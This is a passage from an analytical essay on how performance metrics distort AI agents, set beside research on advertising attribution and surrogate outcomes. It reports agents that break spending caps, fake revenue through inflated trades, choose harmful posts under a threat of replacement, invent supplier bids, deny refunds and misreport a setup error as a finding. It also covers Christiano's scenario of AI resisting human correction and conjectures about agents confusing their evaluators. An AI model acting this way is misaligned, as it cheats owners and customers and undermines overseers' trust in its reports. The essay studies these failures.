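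More pressure doesn't necessarily improve even the measured result. In *EAIR* (2026), teams of agents dealt with customers and could pay them up to $40 in total compensation per quarter. When the researchers added stronger prompts, consequences on the dashboard and warnings from a manager, average payments rose from about $63 to $72, but the success rate for meeting the service standard stayed at 7.3 percent. The agents exceeded the cap in 48 of the 60 runs, usually through several payments that were each within an agent's own limit. Violations were already so common under mild pressure that they had little room to increase.

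Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, had ten models choose internet memes to post for points. Harmful memes often earned the most. The researchers didn't tell the agents this, but did warn them that moderators might remove such posts. When told they had to reach a financial target to stay in the game, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Points mattered in both conditions, so the increase came from the added threat rather than from having a score. Self-preservation doesn't fully explain the choices, though, because when three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they chose harmful memes even more often.

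Sakib and colleagues report that the change happened immediately, with no drift over later rounds, but their runs were too short to rule out drift. GPT-5.1's results are consistent with 9 harmful choices in 23 rounds without the threat and 14 in 23 with it. Under threat, its estimated trend was an increase of 1.2 points per round, or about 26 points over the run, but the statistical test could not distinguish this trend from zero.

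### Agents that run businesses

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee market in which six agents run farms, roasters and retailers. The agents were first told only to maximize net income. Over 90 simulated days, none of the eight models tested traded with the rival roaster or even messaged it.

The researchers then told the agents running the two coffee roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, more than any model had earned in that time without a target. They also told the agents that profit was irrelevant to their evaluation and that the method was up to them. GPT-6 Astra, which ran one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other coffee at hugely inflated prices so that both could record revenue. The firms made such trades in all three runs when the rival was another GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1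 Pro, and in two of three when it was Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the same target, always refused.

These trades resemble the prize draw that brought a shop thousands of useless sign-ups. The agents did cause the revenue, so they earned the credit for it, but the revenue no longer meant that anyone had bought coffee to drink. The trades could even displace real business. In one run with a profit target and loose accounting rules, a roaster turned away orders from both retailers to protect its paper profit from such a trade.

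Adding one sentence to the prompt, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the revenue target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost, which loses the owner money. The multitask model predicts this behavior when the metric includes revenue but not profit. A test that looked only for misconduct would have missed the problem.

Profit can also be an incomplete metric. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated vending business in which the model finished with a record average balance of $11,182. It invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Withholding a refund leaves more money in the final balance, which is the score. Every run had profit as its goal, so the test doesn't show how the model would treat customers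 without that goal.

Naming a metric doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue it well. In 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's office. Its instructions, as quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, included "Your task is to generate profits." The shop lost money, partly because employees manipulated the agent. A discount pleases the customer immediately, while the loss shows up later in the accounts, so a model trained to please people may have been responding to the more visible result.

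Anthropic later gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, to put it under more pressure to perform. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but that overall results were mixed. The shopkeeper also received new tools at this stage, so the manager may not have caused all of the improvement.

### Models tuned to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message most readers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

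The readers judged the messages without the product descriptions, biographies or articles behind them. Accuracy could therefore affect the score only if it happened to make a message more appealing. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after the second version of it:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
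| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging harmful behavior on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the changes are small. If each rate comes from the 1,024 held-out test items, Qwen's false social media posts increased from about 17 to 49, which is unlikely to be chance. Its misleading sales pitches increased from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. Qwen's sales also hardly improved, so dishonesty can't have been a tradeoff for success in that case. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

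The paper's best-known figures overstate how closely success and dishonesty go together. The abstract pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but according to the paper's tables, the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. The social media figures, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation, both come from the same model and training method.

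Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's 56 percent of the time, so the training taught the model something about persuading humans. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, which doesn't separate the effect of training to win votes from the effect of further training on the models' own writing. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help distinguish the two effects.

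### Whether the metric was responsible

An agent can break rules for reasons unrelated to a metric. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that making tasks longer or tools less reliable was enough to make agents violate more constraints, especially ones the user had stated explicitly. If an agent ignores more instructions in its fourth week than in its first, the cause may be the length of its history rather than the metric.

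To attribute the behavior to a metric, researchers need to run the same agents on the same task without it. Few of these experiments come close:

| Experiment | Main problem | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Rule-breaking | Same job with an easier target |
| Li and colleagues | Rule-breaking | Softer wording of the same KPI |
| *EAIR* | Rule-breaking | Milder pressure |
| Sakib and colleagues | Harmful posts | Same points without the threat |
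| Sugiura and colleagues | Inflated sales, then neglect of profit | No revenue target, but still told to maximize net income |
| El and Zou | Neglect of accuracy | Model before training |
| TechRepublic's vending test | Rule-breaking and neglect of customers | None |
| Technically's newsletter | Neglect of lead quality | None |

The strongest evidence shows that raising a target, or attaching a threat to it, can make agents break rules they had been following. There is less evidence about neglect, because measuring it requires researchers to track outcomes that the agent's instructions don't mention. None of the experiments measured false credit.

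### Agents compared with ad bidders

Bidding software has no information about why an advertiser wants sales, so it can't account for a marketing newsletter having no use for cleaning companies unless someone builds that into its score. A language-model agent can work this out from its instructions, ask the owner, or report that the count includes the wrong people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did something similar in the coffee market when it declined to record revenue with "no real economic substance."

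But an agent that can understand the purpose may still not act on it. The newsletter agent was asked to find qualified subscribers and could have checked on the first day who was subscribing. The models in Li and colleagues' study could recognize their own violations afterward. An agent may therefore only need a reason to use what it already knows, whereas a bidder that neglects something always needs a better score or more data.

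The amount of data also differs greatly. Suppose the newsletter agent had divided its money evenly among its roughly 50 ads, and all were equally good. Each would have brought in about five leads, give or take two. The luckiest would probably have brought in ten or eleven and seemed twice as good as the average. If each ad had brought in about 2,000 leads instead, the luckiest would have looked only about 5 percent better than average. An agent that always expands its best-looking ad will often be choosing one that was just lucky, though its general knowledge of advertising may protect it from some mistakes that a new bidding system would make.

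Agents also make ordinary errors with figures. *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real data-analysis requests from users of an advertising platform. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on its first attempt 77 percent of the time, and 61 percent on the hardest requests. An agent that moves a budget toward the wrong ads may therefore have misread a report, rather than favored whatever the report measures.

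The most serious difference is that an agent can affect which outcomes get recorded. The publishers in Huang's model could raise an ad's conversion rate by choosing which visitors saw it, but the count of conversions was still accurate. The clinical trial agent changed the patient records. Even an honest agent decides which figures to collect and what to report. In the multitask model, the measure is fixed. If the worker can alter it, a high score may not show that any effort went into the scored task.

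### Which advertising findings carry over

An AI agent that manages advertising by moving money toward the ads with the most credited sales per dollar will misspend it just as bidding software does, because some ads get credit for sales that would have happened without them. The agent could instead notice that people searching for a company's name were probably going to its site anyway, and propose a holdout experiment.

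None of these studies tested whether agents drift toward the outcomes that are easiest to measure. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped two advertising campaigns after poor returns and cut a third to $2 a day, after which the third became profitable. GLM-5.2 received similar feedback but adjusted less well. This comparison measures how well agents act on the returns they see, but not whether they question those returns.

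AI agents also seem to neglect unmeasured outcomes, as automated advertising systems do. Agents with a revenue target sold below cost, and models trained on readers' votes usually became less accurate. But the size of the effects in advertising can't be used to predict their size in other work. TikTok's figures, for example, depend on who sees its ads and how it counts users, so they provide no estimate for an agent that handles customer complaints or manages a warehouse.

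The agents' behavior often changed abruptly when their instructions or targets changed, unlike the steady, round-by-round movement in the bidding examples. Some models never broke the rules. A company can therefore learn less from the average agent than a platform can from the average bidder, so it has to test the particular model and instructions it plans to use.

No one has yet tested for slow drift, although it is the behavior that agents' notes and the selection of prompts would be most likely to produce. An agent's notes could gradually fill with lessons about cost per lead and contain almost nothing about customers, and a company could keep only its most profitable prompts each month. An experiment could test for this drift by running many copies of the same agent for several months, some with a metric on their dashboards and some without, and measuring outcomes that neither group reports.

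False credit, where an agent is credited with outcomes that would have happened anyway, is also untested outside advertising. For example, a support agent might get credit for every complaint that ends within a day. Some customers would have solved the problem themselves by then, so the agent could improve its figures by answering the easy complaints first, even if it reported everything honestly. To find out how many complaints ended because of the agent, the company would need a holdout experiment in which some customers wait a day for the agent's help.

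## Whether greater capability makes the drift worse

A more capable support agent might solve harder complaints, or it might get better at picking out those that would have ended without its help. The best-known argument that AI progress makes this drift worse is in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

### Christiano's argument

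Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But if Bob wants to know whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he hopes for, nobody can find out by trying it repeatedly. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well. The argument has four premises:

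1. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure easily over short periods.
2. AI strengthens trial and error more than it strengthens judgment, because it can search far more strategies than people can.
3. Society therefore gets better at measurable goals faster than at other goals, and the measurable ones increasingly determine its direction.
4. People correct the proxies for a while, but eventually their corrections stop keeping up.

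Policing illustrates how the fourth premise might work. A police force that wants fewer complaints could discourage people from complaining, so the government also asks residents how safe they feel. The force then learns to create a false sense of security. Christiano expects people to fix such problems at first. But as the systems become more complex, he expects finding fixes to become too hard for human reasoning and to require trial and error, which again optimizes for something easy to measure.

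In Christiano's scenario, people would gradually lose influence over the future rather than face a sudden collapse. They would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when most of them agreed that something had gone wrong. The argument applies only if developers fail at *intent alignment*, building AI that tries to do what its users want. In comments on the essay, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve this well enough to avoid catastrophe.

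### Objections to the premises

The first premise needs qualifying, because trial and error requires many results as well as clear ones. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures, far too few for most machine learning.

Critics used this example against the second premise. They argued that AI might advance unevenly between fields with large and small datasets, or between prediction and causal reasoning, and questioned why the premise singled out measurability. Defenders replied that AI would probably overcome its other weaknesses, and that the difference between what people mean and what they measure was the most likely to last. They were at least partly right about data, since language models now learn most of what they know from ordinary, unlabeled text. Another objection is that the premise treats human judgment as fixed, when people could use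 AI to improve it.

Critics of the third premise asked why nobody could see the predicted effects when companies already used machine learning widely. Others replied by pointing to biased classifiers, whose fairness is hard to measure, and to social media feeds that select for clicks. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives the example of US police departments that keep using biased prediction software because it is cheap and helps them meet crime targets. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned this example in the comments, since people who considered the long-term effects might still prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with only human bias. Showing that society has moved in a worse direction requires comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, and advertisers have the same problem with sales.

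The fourth premise has drawn the most disagreement. In the 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his diet, and the computer's solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar, the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He gave up after a few more attempts and chose a sensible diet himself. Critics see this as normal, because people try a new tool on everything and soon learn where it fails.

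Dantzig could check the diet his computer proposed before anyone ate it, but newer systems can act before a person has reviewed their decisions. Their mistakes are also less obvious than a diet that includes gallons of vinegar. People who think greater capability makes the drift worse add that Christiano's scenario concerns an economy run mostly by AI, which has no precedent.

Carl Shulman, who also commented on the essay, thought a long, slow decline was unlikely. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-driven manipulation, and that if they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the slow stage could look brief to an onlooker. He also expected weaker AI systems to catch most early attempts to tamper with cameras and other sensors, though not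 forever.

Clarke lists five reasons why people might fail to reverse course: competition, lobbying by those who profit, honest disagreement about whether things are getting worse, dependence on the systems, and resistance by the systems themselves. He compares this to the British colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns once others were acquiring them, and trade with the British made the Māori better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Shah found dependence and resistance the most convincing reasons. Christiano gave a similar account on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which almost everybody doing anything in the world is eventually an AI system and so opposes a reversal.

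OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update is consistent with both sides of this dispute, because Christiano also expects early corrections to work.

### Checked and judged work in late 2026

The second premise is easier to test. If it is right, AI should improve faster at work that a program can check than at work that people have to judge.

Recent gains have been very large on work that can be checked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Games also have unambiguous results, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in six months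 the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty.

Models do worse when people judge the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

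The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still fell short of the standard for employees.

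| Work | Best score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 98% |
| *Slay the Spire*, base difficulty | 98% |
| *Slay the Spire*, hardest difficulty | 20% |
| APEX-Agents: banking, law and consulting | 75.5% |
| Epoch's own work | 65% of criteria |
| GDPx: 11 professional and technical fields | 12% |

The last two professional tests fit the second premise, but other rows don't. A program can tell who won a game at any difficulty, yet the best model wins only a fifth of its runs at the hardest setting, while top players win about 85 percent. Meanwhile, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that a model scored 75.5 percent on professional tasks that take people several hours. Mercor sells its experts' help with building such tests, and its tasks may be more clearly defined than Epoch's.

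The 12 percent figure comes from *GDPx* (2026), in which Kan, Megalaa and Patel set out to build a test at the limit of what models can do, so a low score was partly intended. They and a colleague updated the results in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) and found that GPT-6.2 Astra led overall but was weak at software engineering, a field with many automatic checks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, finds a similar difference for the earlier Astra, which scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software index. Ease of automatic checking explains some of the unevenness, but the difficulty of the work seems to matter at least as much.

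### Whether the gap is closing

An Epoch researcher tried in an earlier February to hand his own job to AI, and the AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it. This is progress in judged work, but the two attempts used different tasks and scoring, so they don't give a rate of improvement to compare with the six months in *Slay the Spire*.

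Even a consistent series of scores could mislead. Suppose ability at both kinds of work rises at the same steady rate, with judged work always the same distance behind, and scores follow the usual S-shaped curve:

| Stage | Checked work | Judged work | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| Middle | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| Late | 98% | 88% | 10 |

The gap in scores widens and then closes, even though the real lag stays the same. FrontierMath is already in the late stage, so its gap with almost any other test can only shrink. A better comparison would measure the number of months between a model's success at a checked task and a model's success at a judged task that takes people equally long.

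The percentage of criteria a model meets also doesn't show how soon its work will become usable. If a task has ten criteria and the model has an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per criterion, it meets all ten 60 percent of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, but judged work could still go from nearly useless to mostly acceptable with a fairly small improvement per criterion. The present gap is large, and the evidence doesn't show whether it is growing.

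The third premise requires both that ability is uneven and that companies act on that unevenness. Developers do have uneven measurements to work from. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 AI benchmarks with the US government's list of occupations and found that the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5 percent. They reach 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 in healthcare practice and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. If developers improve whatever they can score, nurses and teachers will wait longer for useful AI than programmers will.

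But Epoch's response to its results counts against the premise. It gave AI the chart-making, which AI could do to Epoch's standard, and kept the experiments, which AI did badly. A firm that does this gets faster at some of its work without getting worse at the rest. Christiano's scenario requires firms to stop checking AI's work, or to lose the ability to tell when they should have checked it.

### Wang and Huang's argument about tools

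Wang and Huang's Proposition 2 offers a mathematical reason why checking might fall behind. Giving an agent another tool, such as a calendar or a payment system, adds at least one thing that can go well or badly. It also adds possible interactions with every tool the agent already has. With $T$ tools, the number of qualities that matter is at least

$$N(T)=T+\alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact. Checking each quality costs at least some fixed amount. Adding a tool costs about the same each time, but testing it against all the existing tools costs more each time. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that evaluation covers must approach zero.

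Suppose a fifth of tool pairs interact, and a company can check 1.5 qualities per tool. In the last column below, the qualities no longer matter equally. The second most important quality matters half as much as the first, the third matters one-third as much as the first, and so on. The company checks the most important ones first.

| Tools | Qualities | Share checked | Share checked, weighted by importance |
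|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 79% | 94% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 14% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1.5% | 65% |

The unweighted share goes to zero, as the proposition states, but the weighted share never falls below half. Weighting assumes that the company knows which qualities matter most, and OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy shows that a company can get this wrong. The unweighted share also depends on how finely an analyst divides the qualities. Splitting each of the four unchecked qualities of the agent with ten tools into 25 smaller ones lowers coverage from 79 to 13 percent without changing the agent. Wang and Huang accept that the number of qualities is subjective and reply that their results hold as long as evaluation misses some. That is true of Proposition 1, which needs only one omission, but Proposition 2 is about the share, which changes with the number of qualities.

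Wang and Huang regard spending that grows with the square of the number of tools as unsustainable, but it may be sustainable if AI does the checking. Fully evaluating the agent with 1,000 tools would cost about $100 million at $1,000 of an engineer's time per quality, but $1 million at $10 per automatic check.

According to the proposition's last part, an agent with enough tools has worse distortion than any system with a given level of coverage. The proof relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, but Proposition 1, which it cites for this, shows only that some distortion exists. In the model, distortion can fall as coverage falls. If the evaluation covered nothing, every effective weight would be $1-\lambda$ times the true weight, and the agent would divide its effort perfectly.

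The table shows the value lost when there are many equally important qualities, each with square-root returns. In the two middle columns, the evaluation rewards each covered quality at its true weight. In the last column, the total reward stays fixed, so it is spread over fewer qualities as coverage falls.

| Share of qualities covered | Loss at $\lambda=0.5$ | Loss at $\lambda=0.9$ | Loss at $\lambda=0.5$, fixed total reward |
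|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 23% | 11% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 42% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 23% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 4% | 94% |

With true weights, the loss peaks and then shrinks, because a score that covers almost nothing has little effect on the agent. With a fixed total reward, the loss keeps rising, as Wang and Huang claim. Many training methods rescale scores before using them, so the last column is more realistic for an agent trained on the score. The claim may well hold in practice, but it needs an assumption about the reward that the paper doesn't state.

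Wang and Huang propose a test that gives the same model more tools and measures whether the qualities outside its evaluation get worse. The test would also need a version with no score, since more tools can make a job harder for reasons unrelated to the evaluation.

### A possible capability threshold

In both propositions the evaluation stays the same whatever the agent does. Wang and Huang also consider an agent that could weaken the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess, but they offer their two claims about this case as conjectures, with only partial arguments.

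First, an agent puts effort into confusing its evaluator only above a threshold of capability. Until then, it gains more by doing the work than by making the work hard to evaluate, but the returns to work diminish as it does more. For example, suppose effort $e$ on the work adds $2\sqrt e$ to the score, and each unit of effort put into confusing the evaluator adds 0.05. One more unit of work adds about $1/\sqrt e$, which is more than 0.05 until $e$ reaches 400. An agent with 300 units of effort available therefore does only the work, while one with 1,000 puts 400 into the work and the other 600 into confusing the evaluator.

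The second conjecture is that people may be worse off with an agent above the threshold than with a weaker one. The example doesn't show this, because useful work levels off at 400 units and never declines, so greater capability is wasted but not harmful. For the outcome to get worse, confusing the evaluator must also damage the work or draw effort away from it.

Wang and Huang say their argument falls short of a proof because they have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation changes steadily with capability, which would rule out several crossings. They also assume that evaluation never becomes more effective as the agent improves. This would be reasonable if the same person always did the evaluation in the same few minutes, but a developer can also use a better model to evaluate.

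Manipulation may not require much capability. The small models that Wen and colleagues trained for approval learned to write more convincing arguments for wrong answers, which made their answers harder to evaluate. The models showed no sign of weighing the drawbacks of manipulation, so the result neither confirms that a capability threshold exists nor shows that models are still well below one.

### How capability could reduce drift

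A stronger search can widen the gap between score and true value and still lead to a better outcome. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 options scores about 3.5 points above average but is worth only 1.8. The best-scoring of 10,000 scores 5.4 and is worth 2.7. The gap is larger, but the chosen option is better. Halving the error's standard deviation while still searching 100 options raises the winner's value to about 2.2 and shrinks the gap to about 0.6. Rare, very large errors would make the extra search much less useful. Whether greater capability helps therefore depends on how much of it goes into searching for options and how much into judging them.

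Better models may not need such precise instructions. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most intent-aligned model and reports significant progress in understanding what users want. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that testimonials for Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 for vetted groups, also praise its grasp of intent but are AI-written. These are companies' descriptions of their own products. A model can also understand a rule and still break it, as several agents with performance targets did. In Wang and Huang's terms, better understanding helps only if it also lowers $\lambda$, the share of motivation that comes from the score.

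The evidence is firmer that greater capability can let programs check work that once required expert judgment. Mathematicians traditionally relied on expert referees to decide whether a long proof was correct. When a model can write a proof in a form that a program checks, the referees no longer have to find the errors themselves. This makes the outcome easier to measure, which works against Christiano's second premise. It is harder to see how anyone could make the quality of an experiment plan checkable in this way, and a model that mistakes its own setup error for a discovery can't yet be relied on to judge such plans.

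Capable models could also forecast slow effects, so that people wouldn't have to wait to see them. In 2026 they still miss some that follow directly from known rules. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, describes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve her tax exclusion on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the whole exclusion if the sale were delayed past then.

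## Ways to bring neglected outcomes back into the objective

People can't yet rely on a model that fails to account for a tax deadline ten months away to forecast slow effects, so they still have to measure those effects themselves. Measuring everything slowly would cost too much, so advertisers usually run experiments on some campaigns and use the results to correct the quick figures for the rest, as TikTok did with its attribution figures.

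### Correcting fast figures with slow experiments

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, treat this correction as a prediction problem. They train a model on campaigns that ran as experiments, for which they know how many conversions the ads caused per dollar. The model learns to predict that number from facts an advertiser would have without a control group, such as the campaign's settings, total conversions and last-click conversions. An advertiser can then apply the model to campaigns that were not experiments.

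A biased figure can be useful if its bias follows a pattern. In the data, last-click counts averaged 1.2 times the number of conversions the ads caused for e-commerce companies, and twice the number for travel companies. A model that learns this pattern can correct for it by halving the travel companies' counts.

The data come from 998 pairs of test and control groups at Meta, the owner of Facebook, between November 2019 and March 2020. Many advertisers measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, so there are 2,226 effects to predict. The table shows how much of the variation in conversions caused per dollar each method explained in campaigns left out of the model's training data. Predicting the average for every campaign would explain none of that variation.

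| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Last-click conversions within 7 days, taken at face value | 19% |
| Model with campaign settings | 35% |
| Model with settings and total conversions | 46% |
| Model with settings, total conversions and 7-day last-click conversions | 85% |
| Model with all available facts | 88% |

Adding last-click conversions improved the model more than anything else. Their rank correlation with the conversions that ads caused was 0.89, so they usually put campaigns in roughly the right order. Gordon and colleagues think the correlation is high because people on Facebook are browsing rather than looking for a particular shop, and they warn against expecting the same from search ads. Some of the correlation probably also comes from mixing outcomes, since almost any measure will show more page views per dollar than purchases. Within each type of outcome,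 using last-click conversions directly as the estimate predicted worse than using the average, while the full model explained 85 to 92 percent of the variation.

The model's advantage was smaller when the researchers looked at decisions. They assumed that a manager would call a campaign a success if it caused enough conversions per dollar. Decisions based on the model differed from those based on the experiment in 8 to 12 percent of campaigns, compared with 12 to 20 percent for last-click attribution. Many campaigns are so good or so bad that even a crude estimate leads to the right decision. But most of the errors from last-click attribution were failed campaigns counted as successes, while the model's errors were more balanced.

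This method needs many experiments, so it suits a platform better than a single shop. A model trained on 50 effects explained 37 percent of the variation, compared with 72 percent for one trained on 400. Accuracy fell to 72 percent for advertisers that weren't in the training data. It fell from 81 to 60 percent when a model trained on 2019 campaigns predicted those from 2020. All the data come from a four-month period, so this drop may have more to do with the end of the holiday shopping season than with the age of the data.

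These results show how well the model works as a measure, but not what would happen if software tried to raise its predictions. Suppose the model has learned that ads in one kind of campaign cause 70 of every 100 last-click sales. Bidding software could raise the prediction by finding loyal customers who click an ad before every purchase. A campaign aimed at them might have 200 last-click sales, and the model would predict that the ads caused 140 of those sales even if they caused only 20.

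Gordon and colleagues state that the method assumes a stable relationship between the recorded figures and the ads' effects. They recommend that platforms keep running experiments in the background, without advertisers' involvement, and add recent campaigns to the training data. These experiments would expose the loyal-customer problem, but only after the software had spent some money on it.

### Optimizing the corrected figure

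Since 2025, Meta has offered advertisers a setting called Incremental Attribution, which corrects the target by aiming ads at conversions the ads are likely to cause. Meta announced it on June 4 of that year, according to PPC Land's *Meta tests profit based ROAS optimization for advertisers*. AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* reports that Meta trained the system on data from thousands of past campaigns, so advertisers can use it without withholding ads from anyone. The choice of attribution model "informs ad delivery," according to Meta documentation quoted by Social Media Today, so switching models can change who sees an ad as well as how Meta counts the results.

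Meta told AdExchanger that advertisers who tested the setting got, on average, 46 percent more conversions caused by their ads than advertisers who kept their usual campaigns. Meta's *2026* (2026) reports a 24 percent gain over standard attribution for a version released in late 2025.

Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments, found a less consistent benefit. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) divides the return that ads caused under the new setting by the return they caused under the standard one. A ratio above 1 favors the new setting:

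| | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All brands | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 80% interval | 0.58–1.10 | 1.11–1.43 |
| Brands that sell only directly to customers | 0.94 | 1.38 |
| Brands that also sell through other channels | 0.76 | 1.02 |

Some of these experiments ran both settings side by side with equal budgets. Others compared a campaign using the new setting with separate tests of the same brand's standard campaigns, so differences in timing could have affected the results.

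The intervals are also narrower than the usual 95 percent ones. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95 percent intervals would be about 0.49 to 1.30 and 1.04 to 1.53. The change between the two years is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is suggestive but could be due to chance.

The mix of advertisers also changed. The ratios in the table imply that brands selling only directly had about 25 percent of the weight in the first year and 70 percent in the second. If the mix had stayed the same, the second year's ratio would have been about 1.10. Both kinds of brand had better results in the second year, so the setting may well have improved, but by less than the change in the headline figures.

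The new setting's poor first year may have been bad luck. But a target closer to what advertisers want can also perform worse because the data behind it is less reliable. Meta can record clicks and purchases, but it has to predict which purchases an ad caused, and those predictions may contain large errors.

If scores and true effects follow bell curves, the benefit of choosing the people with the highest scores is proportional to the correlation between score and effect. Suppose last-click credit has a correlation of 0.6 with an ad's effect on each person, and an unbiased but noisy prediction of the effect has a correlation of 0.5. Software that uses the prediction will gain about a sixth less than software that uses last-click credit, even though the prediction estimates the effect itself. It will gain more once better data raises the prediction's correlation above 0.6.

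Haus's results would fit this explanation but don't confirm it. Among brands that tested the setting more than once, some improved and others got worse. The prediction may also have become less accurate when Meta began optimizing for it, since its training data came mostly from campaigns with other goals. In Huang's simulations of publisher payments, causal credit earned less than last-touch credit, which is another reason to test a corrected objective against the old one before adopting it.

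### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Even a well-run experiment can't measure a five-year effect after five weeks. Medical researchers often use a *surrogate*, an early outcome that stands in for a later one, such as tumor size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome.

Their method uses two sets of data. The experiment records who received a treatment and what happened soon afterward. A second set, usually from older records, contains early and late outcomes but not who received the treatment. From the older records, researchers estimate the *surrogate index*:

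$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

The index is the average late outcome $Y$ among people with early outcomes $s$ and background characteristics $x$. The researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment, then estimate the long-term effect as the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose smaller classes raise math scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2 in an experiment. In older records, the graduation rate rises by 0.5 percentage points for each extra point in math and by 0.3 for each extra point in reading. The school can then predict that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by $4\times0.5+2\times0.3=2.6$ percentage points, without waiting for the children to reach graduation age.

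The key assumption is *surrogacy*, that the whole long-term effect of the treatment shows up in the early outcomes. If smaller classes also teach persistence, and persistence helps students graduate regardless of their scores, the index misses that benefit. Like any other proxy, an index can therefore neglect effects that its measures don't capture. Researchers can't test the assumption with only these two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

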